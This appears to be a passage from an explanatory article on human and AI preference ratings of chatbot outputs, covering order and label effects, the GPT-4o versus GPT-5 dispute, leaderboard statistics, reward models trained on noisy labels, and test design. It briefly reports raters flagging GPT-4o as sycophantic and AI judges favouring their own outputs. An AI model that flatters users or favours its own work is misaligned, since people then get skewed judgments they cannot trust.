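| Raters | A's share on the left | A's share on the right | Average | Same output chosen after a swap |
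|---|---|---|---|---|
| All always pick the left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick the left, half the right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The bottom three groups differ only in the last column, which requires the same rater to judge the same pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a test in which people judged 15 pairs of outputs for each of 25 instructions, then judged them again with the two outputs in each pair swapped. The researchers calculated a separate bias score for each person, so opposite habits in different people could not cancel out.

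Some raters will change their answer even when the options stay in the same order, so a study that swaps the options also needs some repeats in the original order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used both tests with a language model. In one set of comparisons, the average position bias was 0.3 percentage points, but swapping the options changed the winner in 8.5 percent of pairs. Repeating requests in the same order changed it in 1.4 percent. Order therefore affected individual choices, but in directions that nearly cancelled out. With human raters, the rate of change on same-order repeats would be much higher, and only the excess over that rate would be evidence of an order effect.

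Perfect counterbalancing stops a habit of clicking on the left from favouring either system, but it leaves every guess in the data, where each one still looks like a preference.

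## How does knowing the source change the rating?

When raters know, or think they know, where an output came from, their ratings can change even if the output stays the same. This is called an identity effect. Balancing the order of two outputs does not remove it. Researchers measure it by showing people the same texts under different source labels.

### Swapping the labels

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested how knowing the source changes ratings on three writing tasks. In the first, an AI model rephrased the opening of a Wikipedia article, and raters chose the more readable version. In the second, raters read a news article and chose between a human summary and an AI one. In the third, they chose the paragraph that better supported an argument, for example that social media should verify its users. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model each wrote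 200 texts per task. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, made 16,200 judgments in all.

A third of the judgments were blind. Raters saw texts "1" and "2", guessed which one a human had written and then chose the one they preferred. Another third had correct labels, "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". For the final third, the researchers secretly swapped the two labels. The table shows how often raters chose the text that a human had really written.

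| Task | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Correct minus swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33 points |
| Summarization | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37 points |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32 points |

Blind raters slightly preferred the AI texts. With correct labels, raters preferred the human texts by a wide margin, and with swapped labels they preferred the AI texts by an even wider one. Zhu and colleagues put the preference for text labelled human at "over 30%". This is a relative increase over the blind result (64.8 / 48.8 = 1.33). The absolute increase is about 15 or 16 percentage points.

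Raters preferred the human texts when the labels were correct, but this could have been because of either the writing or the label. The blind condition helps separate the two, but it also changed the task, since only blind raters had to guess the source before choosing. Swapping the labels changes only which label goes with which text.

The formula for order effects works here too, with the label in place of position. Let δ be how much raters prefer the human text itself, and λ the advantage that a text gains from having the human label while its rival has the AI label. Then

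$$P(\text{human text, correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta+\lambda}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{human text, swapped}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\lambda}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For rephrasing, the two results give a label effect λ of about 0.61 and a text effect δ of about −0.07, so the label had a large effect on ratings while the text made almost no difference. With λ removed, the model predicts that human texts would win 48.0 percent of blind comparisons, close to the 48.8 percent that Zhu and colleagues observed. The averages would look much the same if raters chose the text labeled human in a third of the judgments and ignored the labels in the rest.

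Like order, a label matters less when one option is clearly better. With the same λ, a text that wins 92 percent of blind comparisons would win 97 percent with one labelling and still win 84 percent with the labels swapped. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that recommend products. The models favoured well-known brands when the products looked the same, but chose the known brand less than 5 percent of the time when an invented brand had better specifications.

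Blind raters guessed the author wrongly about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, but only 43.1 percent of the time for summaries. With 1,800 judgments, the result for summaries is clearly better than chance, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that raters could not tell human and AI texts apart. The labels may also have acted as a hint, because a worker earning about 50 cents who sees two nearly equal paragraphs, one labeled "Human Generated", may suspect that the study is about the label.

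### Replications and exceptions

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how source labels affect people's choices between human and AI literary texts. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose the version that better matched each style. They chose the AI version 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels and 61.5 percent with swapped labels.

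The label effect was 13.7 points, well under half of what Zhu and colleagues found, but large enough to eliminate GPT-4's lead. The effect may have been smaller because raters were asked whether a passage sounds like Cockney, which is partly a matter of fact. The label "by Queneau" named a respected author, so some of the effect may reflect his reputation rather than a general preference for human writing.

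Other experiments found no clear effect. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) had Claude write two very short stories and showed each of 254 people one of them, under a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. Ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. None of these differences was significant, but the margin of error on the human name's lead over Claude's runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 points, so a moderate penalty for AI remains possible.

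The label did affect people's estimates of how long the story had taken to write, which were 148 minutes with the human name and 6 minutes with Claude's. People who felt positive about AI were much more willing than people who felt negative about AI to recommend the story when it was labelled as Claude's. Label effects in opposite directions can therefore average out to near zero, just as opposite habits of choosing the left or right option do.

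People in that experiment saw one story with at most one label, whereas raters in the two swapping experiments saw a human label and an AI label side by side. This difference may matter a good deal, given an earlier study of Airbnb profiles that *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes. People had written all the profiles, and calling one AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A pairwise comparison with one label of each kind always presents such a mixture.

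Most results in the wider literature show a penalty for AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. However, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which an AI label had no significant effect on either human or AI content. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), students even answered questions better when a tip was labeled as AI, whoever had written it. The researchers suggest that students may have checked those tips more carefully. This result concerns test scores, so students might still have rated the same tips lower.

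### GPT-4o against GPT-5

Knowing which system wrote an output can also matter when both outputs come from AI, because people have opinions about particular systems. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users complained within hours that the new model was cold and robotic. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day later. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

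The people who complained about GPT-5 knew which model they were using, so they could have been reacting to its answers, its name or the loss of something familiar. An anonymous developer built a website where visitors saw unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the same prompt and voted for the one they preferred. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the site showed them which model they had favoured. Among users who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had favoured GPT-5.

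A single result from the site is weak evidence of a preference. In five forced choices, a person who guesses every time will always "favour" one model by at least 3 to 2, and will choose the same model all five times about once in 16 attempts. Even over 20 rounds, a guesser will favour one model by 15 to 5 or more about once in 24 attempts.

The posted results also come from people who chose both to take the test and to share the outcome. People may have been more likely to share a result that surprised them or that they felt proved them right.

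Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, ran a more careful comparison at its own expense. It had 490 paid raters hold 850 conversations on personal topics such as dating, venting and life advice. GPT-4o and GPT-5, labelled A and B in random order, both answered each prompt. Raters assessed both answers on 13 qualities and gave an overall preference. GPT-4o won 48 percent of the comparisons, GPT-5 won 43 percent, and 9 percent were ties.

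This gap is too small to establish the clear preference for GPT-4o that Surge AI reports. If the models were equally popular, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The margin of error runs from a 1-point lead for GPT-5 to an 11-point lead for GPT-4o.

Raters probably weren't guessing, even though they split almost evenly, because their comments describe specific differences and opposite tastes. One rater felt that GPT-4o answered like a friend who understood the emotion in the message. Another found its reassurance slightly sycophantic and preferred GPT-5's practical advice. Raters also marked sycophancy, or excessive flattery, as a problem in 9 percent of cases for GPT-4o and 2 percent for GPT-5. Repeating some comparisons would have shown how steady these preferences were.

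### Were the complaints about the name?

The complaints may have reflected a real preference rather than an identity effect, even though blind raters hardly cared which model they got, because the blind raters and the complainers were different people. Suppose 10 users in 100 always prefer GPT-4o, and the other 90 prefer GPT-5 in 58 percent of comparisons. GPT-5 would win 52 percent of a blind vote, and the 10 who complained would still be right that they prefer GPT-4o.

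The complaints also covered things that a blind vote between two answers to a stranger's prompt can't measure. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example by treating it as a companion. Other users had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around them, and some objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

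Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini all averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. But an AI judge gave those scores, and GPT-5-mini is not the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Surge AI's human raters often flagged both GPT-4o and GPT-5 as robotic, but they flagged GPT-4o less often. The empathy scores are therefore weak evidence that users imagined the change.

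A direct test would be to recruit people who say they prefer GPT-4o and give each of them many blind comparisons, using their own prompts. If they chose GPT-4o about half the time, their stated preference would have to come from its name, its familiarity or something that emerges only over long use. If they chose it 80 percent of the time, the answers would explain much of their preference.

### False descriptions of a model

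Researchers can also measure the effect of a system's reputation by telling people they are using a different model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people a model to use and a model they were told they were using. Each person read a page introducing a GPT or Claude model, which might be better or worse than the one they actually used. They then used their assigned model for three tasks: recreating an image, drafting a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms.

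Some people read a description of a better model than the one they would use, and others read a description of a worse one. Before starting the three tasks, the first group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for the second group. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

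Experience may correct a false reputation, but that would explain only part of the narrowing. Only the weaker models could be oversold and only the stronger ones undersold, so the oversold group had worse models on average, and the ratings would have converged somewhat for that reason alone.

In Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), everyone used the same model, GPT-4o mini, but chose between what looked like two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Among the 173 people who also saw an energy rating, 68 chose the three-star model, which appeared to use less energy. They reported lower satisfaction than those who chose the five-star model (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated quality lower. Since people picked their own model, those who chose the three-star model may simply have been harder to please.

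Neither experiment isolates the effect of a model's name. Morabito and colleagues also showed release dates and capability scores, while Klesel and Messer gave both models the same invented name. Both experiments also measured people's impressions of one system after using it, which may differ from choosing between two answers. Morabito and colleagues warn that the preference votes behind public leaderboards partly measure expectations. Arena hides model names until after the vote, so this warning can apply there only if voters recognise the models anyway.

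### How blinding fails

Even when the name is hidden, raters may recognize the source from the length, formatting or tone. GPT-4o used many emojis, and GPT-5 often ended its answers by offering to do something else. Anyone who had followed the argument in August 2025 would have known some of these signs. The developer of the voting site told both models to give short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, length may also have given away the AI summaries, which averaged 44 words compared with 36 for the human ones.

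Blinding can fail even if only a few raters recognise a system. Suppose raters recognise GPT-4o in a fifth of comparisons and choose it in 63 percent of those out of loyalty, while the other comparisons split evenly. GPT-4o would then get 52.6 percent of the votes (0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.5), almost exactly its share in Surge AI's study when ties are excluded. There is no evidence that this happened, but the result alone can't rule it out.

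Raters who don't recognise the source may still form a belief about it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures came from a human or an AI, then named a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while people who hadn't chosen that picture judged it human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The pattern was as strong for AI pictures as for human ones and held for all 50.

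As with the poems by ChatGPT and famous poets, the data can't show whether the raters' liking or their belief about the source came first. If belief does affect liking, each rater's own guess about the source still affects the rating when the labels are removed.

Checking whether blinding worked is also hard. If researchers ask raters to guess the source before they choose, as Zhu and colleagues did, the guess may influence the choice. If they ask afterwards, the choice may influence the guess, because a rater who likes GPT-4o will tend to assume it wrote the answer they preferred. It would be cleaner to ask a separate group of similar people to identify the sources without stating a preference.

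### What removing style costs

Researchers can make systems harder to recognise by removing their style, but style may be what people prefer. Users who missed GPT-4o talked about its warmth and expansive answers. A test that limits both models to a few plain sentences removes much of what those users wanted. The limit may also change the content of the answers, since a model that has to be brief will leave out some of its advice.

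This could be why GPT-5 came out slightly ahead on the voting site and slightly behind in Surge AI's study, which did not change the style. The prompts could also be a reason, since the site included technical problems and Surge AI's raters discussed only personal topics. With leads this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

Which version to use depends on what the developer wants to know. Full answers show which product people would rather read, but some raters may vote for a system they recognise. Plain answers reduce that risk and show which content people prefer, but users will never see the model's answers in that form. Testing both versions with the same prompts and raters would show how much of the preference depends on style, although some of that effect could still come from raters recognising the system.

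Source labels can also bias AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 of their own blog posts under true and false names. False names often reversed the rankings. Claude's posts got 60 percent of Claude's votes under their true name but 18 percent when labelled as Gemini's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that showing true names hardly mattered when eight models ranked answers to doctors' questions. Each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when they were visible. This study used only true names, which add little if a judge already favours its own style, whereas a false name can work against that preference.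 In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in style by having models judge lists of prewritten story ingredients. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with "another language model", whichever model had really made the selection.

### When the source is a good reason

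People often care about more than the text, and calling every identity effect a bias assumes that they shouldn't. Someone may value a poem because a person worked on it, or a letter of condolence because a friend wrote it. If they learn that a machine produced it in six seconds, that reason is gone, even though every word is the same.

The source can also be evidence about things the rater can't check. A patient who reads two plausible answers about a drug may reasonably trust the system with the better safety record. A user who has built a year's work around GPT-4o has a good reason to prefer it even if GPT-5 answers one prompt slightly better. A false label can lead such people to the wrong choice even if their reasoning is sound.

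Raters make an error when they use the source to answer a question that is only about the text and they can see everything they need to answer it. Zhu and colleagues asked which paragraph was more readable, and the author's identity can't make a sentence easier to read. For the summaries, raters had the full news article and could check both versions against it. They had little need for the label, but it had a larger effect there than in either of the other tasks.

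It is also an error to treat a preference for an answer's source as evidence of the answer's quality. If people choose an answer because they trust its maker, a developer who trains a model on that choice will reward whatever happened to be in the answer. A study meant to improve the writing should therefore hide the source as well as possible, while one meant to predict which chatbot people will pay for should show the real names, because customers will see them too.

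## What do such ratings do to rankings and trained models?

Guesses that split evenly between two options shrink a real preference margin but leave the same option ahead. If something biases the guesses toward one option, they can reverse a real margin or create one where nobody has a preference.

The mixture model from earlier shows both effects. With *D* as the discrimination share, π as A's share of the judgments with a perceived difference and *b* as A's share of the guesses, A's margin is

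$$\delta = D\left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + (1-D)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first term comes from people's preferences. The second comes from the guesses, and is zero when they are fair.

### Fair guesses shrink the margin

In the earlier example, A got 59 percent of the votes because raters perceived a difference in 30 percent of judgments and picked A in 80 percent of those. A's share is 30 percentage points above 50 percent in that group, but only 0.3 × 30 = 9 points above it over all judgments.

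Smaller margins take more votes to detect. For a 90 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, a study needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments. That is about 29 for a margin of 0.30 and about 325 for 0.09. About 97 of the 325 would rest on a perceived difference, over three times as many as a study without guesses would need, because they have to outweigh the noise from the other 228.

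The 59 percent is still a good forecast of how often people would choose A if they saw both answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) argue similarly that if the best models do equally well on many real requests, arbitrary votes on those requests carry useful information that leaderboard scores should reflect. The 59 percent is misleading only if someone takes it to show how strongly people who notice the difference prefer A.

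Guesses that favor neither option can also reorder a leaderboard by chance when votes are scarce. Zhao and colleagues gave random labels to 10 percent of about 55,000 Arena votes and followed three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one kept its rank. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10 percent of the votes, so a fresh sample of careful votes might also have moved them substantially. With millions of votes, such shifts should mostly disappear.

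### When some differences are harder to see

If raters guessed equally often in every comparison, the gaps between models would all shrink together and the ranking would stay the same. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the ranking may change when some differences are harder to notice than others.

In a version of Xing's example with three chatbots, A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. Everyone who notices a difference between two chatbots prefers the better one, and everyone else picks either with equal probability.

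| Comparison | Judgments with a perceived difference | Result of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20% | 60 to 40 for A |
| A against C | 20% | 60 to 40 for A |
| B against C | 76% | 88 to 12 for B |

A might be the most accurate chatbot, which few raters check, while C writes clumsily, which most raters notice when they see it next to B. A beats both rivals head to head but has 120 wins in total, compared with 128 for B. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first. More votes would only make this wrong ranking more certain, even though raters who couldn't tell the options apart guessed without bias and the majority chose the better option in every pair.

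Xing also checked whether any single set of scores could explain 15,001 Arena votes among 32 models. The win rates departed from the best-fitting scores by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but not by much. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Hidden differences could cause this misfit, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes and prompts.

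### Biased guesses create a margin

Suppose that raters cannot tell two versions of a chatbot apart, but 55 percent of their votes go to whichever is labeled "new version." A study with about 1,050 judgments would have a 90 percent chance of finding a significant preference for the new version. With 10,000 judgments, the 95 percent interval would run from 54 to 56 percent, which would look like solid evidence. On Arena's scale, a 55 percent share corresponds to a 35-point lead, nearly two thirds of the gap between the first- and fiftieth-ranked models in late 2026.

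The label can also outweigh a real preference. Suppose raters perceive a difference in 10 percent of judgments and favour the old version in 80 percent of those. If they guess in the rest, and the label draws 55 percent of those guesses to the new version, the new version gets 51.5 percent of the votes (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.55). The developer would then ship the new version, even though raters usually prefer the old one when they can tell the two apart.

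This kind of bias can affect a leaderboard without any visible sign. Xing shows that if a familiar format gives each model a fixed bonus, a Bradley-Terry fit includes that bonus in each model's score and still matches the votes perfectly. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the votes are unbiased.

### How many votes close comparisons need

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) asked how often preference studies collect enough votes to find a winner. For each of 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive Arena votes (votes for one side), Lee repeatedly drew random samples of the votes and recorded how often a test detected a preference. Lee then compared the results with the formula above.

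Most pairs were easy to rank. At the median margin of 0.32, the better model won 82 percent of the decisive votes, and 26 votes would usually be enough to show that it was better. Six of the 34 pairs, or 17.6 percent, had margins of 0.10 or less.

Lee states that margins this small require 500 or more votes. That figure fits the median margin among the six pairs, 0.072, which requires 506 votes by Lee's formula. About half of the six pairs would need fewer, and a margin of 0.10 requires only 263. These counts exclude ties, which made up about 21 percent of votes on the closest pairs, so a study would need about 640 votes in all to collect 506 decisive ones.

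Close pairs are probably much more common now. Judging by their scores, any two of the top fifty models on Arena's late-2026 leaderboard fall within Lee's limit of 0.10. Showing that the first model beats the fiftieth would take over 400 direct votes between them, and showing the same for two models 10 points apart would take nearly 13,000.

Lee also found close comparisons in other kinds of output. In a dataset of AI images, 14.2 percent of 5,016 comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less. On a site where people could run AI-written programs before voting, 27 of 66 model pairs (41 percent) had margins that small. These shares are rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, two equally good options would split more unevenly than 6 to 4 about a third of the time, and an option that people really prefer 70 percent of the time would get between 4 and 6 votes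 about as often. The difference between 41 percent for code and 17.6 percent for chat doesn't show that code is harder to judge.

Choosing better prompts could help, since raters learn little from prompts on which the models write alike. Lee proves that shifting votes towards the most revealing types of prompt helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the models. When Lee replayed old votes this way, Arena comparisons became no easier to settle. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, the average chance of detecting a difference rose only from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Lee also argues that fixed questions produce larger margins than visitors' own prompts, but the evidence is mixed, as the median margin was lower on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321).

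Lee's main conclusion is that an inconclusive preference study is not evidence that two models are equally good. If people choose one model 56 percent of the time, a study with 100 votes will miss the preference about 78 percent of the time. A developer needs an equivalence test to show that a margin is small enough to ignore, as with a triangle test.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, option A wins 56 percent of 50 votes, and the formula gives a sample size of 731 votes for the full study. But a pilot that small is compatible with a true share from about 42 to 69 percent, so the sample size could be wrong by a factor of ten, or the study could be looking for a preference that doesn't exist. It seems safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would change the decision.

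### Old version against new version

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) show in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that leaderboard scores are least reliable when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor.

They analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024. To the Bradley-Terry formula they added a multiplier *k* for related models:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r_A - r_B)}}$$

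With unrelated models as the baseline (*k* = 1), the estimated *k* was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent. In one pairing of two sizes, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

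Closely related models ought to be harder to tell apart, and voters did call more ties between them. They called a tie 44 percent of the time for two versions of a model and 43 percent for two sizes, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. But when they picked a winner, they agreed on it more than the scores predicted.

The d-prime model offers an explanation. If two answers share a style, a rater who happens to dislike that style today will mark both down, and the effect cancels out. With a correlation of ρ between the two impressions, the chance of choosing A becomes

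$$P(\text{A}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where δ is again the distance in liking. The more the answers share, the less noise remains to hide the better one. A *k* of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, if impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated.

Bakshi and colleagues point out that Xing's theory predicts the opposite, because voters who can't see a difference should make a comparison less decisive. The tie button may explain part of this conflict, because the researchers dropped ties in both main analyses, and with them many of the voters who saw no difference. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each side, as if those voters had guessed at random, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

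Votes on 53 newer models from 2025 show effects in the same direction, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, but there were too few votes to establish each multiplier separately. Family ties have little effect on the overall ranking. About 89 percent of the 2023–2024 votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for family ties moved no model by more than 8 points.

For choosing between two versions, however, votes that compare them directly are much better. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 points. Votes against unrelated opponents left a bias of about 2.5 points no matter how many were added. But 260 direct votes would not reliably settle a close contest. If the new version's true share is 57 percent, about 540 are needed, according to Lee's formula.

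Reward models might have the same problem, since they are often trained on pairs of answers from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in human ratings of summaries and found a *k* of 1.17 for pairs from the same system, but only 1.02 in the training portion of the data. They consider the test inconclusive.

### Training on wrong labels

Wu, who ran the choice blindness experiment described above, also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of them, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the data.

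A random guess is right half the time, so replacing 20 percent of labels with guesses does about as much harm as swapping 10 percent. The table shows how much less accurately the smaller model predicted people's choices on 8,552 other pairs.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of guesses | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
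| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the effect in the first few rows. The reward signal (the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers) shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved when Wu swapped 16.3 percent of labels for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one, equivalent to guessing on about 33 and 65 percent of them. If guesses simply diluted the signal, a small margin would halve when 50 percent of labels were guesses, which is between the two results.

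Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which answer scores higher. If every gap shrinks by half, the order stays the same, and engineers can double the scores to restore the gaps. But some gaps were small to begin with, and the order of those answers changed. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model's higher-scoring answer differed from the clean model's on 11 percent of test pairs. With 30 percent swapped, it differed on 20 percent.

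These swaps added to errors already in the dataset. According to Wu, the researchers who built the dataset agreed with its raters only about 63 percent of the time. Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

To see whether the damage would affect users, Wu tested best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model chose from between 1 and 64 of them, and a clean reward model graded the choice. Choosing with a clean model raised the grade by 0.335 points over a random pick. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels and was practically zero when 50 percent were swapped.

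That last result is unsurprising, because labels swapped half the time contain no information about what people prefer. A bigger problem for developers is that every reward model, including the one trained on noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 8, so a rising reward score is not evidence that the answers are improving. The noise-trained models also tended to rank answers by length rather than at random. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning and used a model rather than a person as the grader, so the size of the effect on real users remains uncertain.

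### Close pairs and guesses

Wu then swapped 30 percent of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs that a reward model scored furthest apart or those it scored closest together. Swapping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40 percent of the smaller model's choices on the test pairs, compared with 23 percent for the pairs scored furthest apart.

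This matters because people are most likely to guess on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in that group, while guessers would get about half of them right. The experiment probably overstates the effect of guessing on close pairs, because a model can learn a consistent reversal but can't learn anything from random labels.

Close pairs can harm a reward model even when nobody has deliberately swapped the labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20 percent of training pairs with the weakest preferences significantly hurt a reward model's performance on new data. It attributes the noise mainly to inconsistent ratings.

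*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) imitated guessing more closely by replacing labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones. With clean labels, the reward model scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench, a standard test. The score fell to 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7 with half, 72.2 with three quarters and 53.2, close to chance, with all. The model kept about two thirds of its advantage over chance when three quarters of its labels were random. Small differences between these scores mean little, because other runs with slightly altered labels varied between 80.8 and 84.6 percent.

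### Does the noise average out?

The usual reply to worries about guessing is that random errors cancel out with enough data. The results on random labels support this, as does *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), where reward models kept their accuracy until 30 to 40 percent of labels were flipped. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent, as expected from dilution.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the reply a mathematical form. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. If each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, the trained chatbot falls short of the best possible one by an amount of the order of

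$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labels and *d* the number of parameters to learn. If a share 1 − *D* of labels are fair guesses, then ε is half of that share and the first factor equals 1/*D*. To make up for the guesses, the developer needs 1/*D*² times as many labels. With a *D* of 0.3 that is about eleven times as many, the same increase as from 29 to 325 judgments in the preference study.

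The proof assumes that flips are random and happen less than half the time, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the starting chatbot's answers cover the relevant possibilities, and that training corrects for the flip rate. Real guesses can break the first assumption in two ways. Raters may guess more often when differences are hard to see, as in the example with three chatbots, or they may favor answers with some visible feature, such as length.

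*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them according to the answers' length, again using Anthropic's dataset. Ordinary DPO was 63.3 percent accurate with the original labels. With 10 percent of labels flipped, accuracy was 62.3 percent when the flips were random and 51.7 percent, barely better than chance, when they depended on length. With 20 percent flipped, it was 62.9 percent and 54.3 percent respectively. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of flips rose, so the exact values are unreliable, but length-based flips lowered accuracy more than random ones at every rate.

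A reward model usually gets only one label per pair of answers, so the errors from even fair guesses cancel only across different pairs that teach the model the same thing, such as thousands of comparisons between a polite answer and a rude one. If only a few dozen pairs in the dataset concern drug interactions, a handful of unlucky guesses can shape what the model learns about them, however many labels the developer collects on other subjects.

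## Which controls should a preference study use?

Nobody can tell which votes were guesses once a study has collected them, so the researcher has to build in checks from the start. Suppose a developer wants to replace an old chatbot version with a cheaper new one, as long as users don't like it much less. The steps below are in the order the developer would have to make decisions. Several come from food testing, where the standards body ASTM first approved a standard for paired preference tests in 2004.

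### Set the smallest difference that matters

ASTM asks researchers to choose three numbers before the test: the smallest uneven split that would matter, the acceptable risk of reporting a preference that doesn't exist, and the acceptable risk of missing one that does. In the 2012 edition of the standard, ASTM adds that everyone affected by the results should agree on the two risks in advance. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs 158 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60:40 split, and 620 people for the same chance of detecting a 55:45 split.

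The developer only needs to show that the new version isn't much worse than the old one, which calls for a non-inferiority test. ASTM's 2024 edition gives 45:55 as a possible limit, so the new version passes if the results rule out a preference share below 45 percent. If people like both versions equally, the developer needs about 860 independent votes for a 90 percent chance of passing. ASTM advises against calling this a test of "parity", because the developer would be happy to find that people prefer the new version.

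### Test discrimination with separate raters

A developer who also wants to say that users won't notice the change needs an equivalence test of discrimination, with its own limit. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Duo-Trio Test* (2025) uses the same procedure to test for equivalence as to test for a difference, changing only the risks and the limit.

The table gives the approximate number of independent trials needed for a 90 percent chance of passing at the 5 percent level when raters perceive no difference.

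| Test | Limit: d-prime of 1 | Limit: d-prime of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC (attribute named) | 27 | 110 |
| Tetrad | 80 | 1,000 |
| Triangle | 280 | 3,800 |

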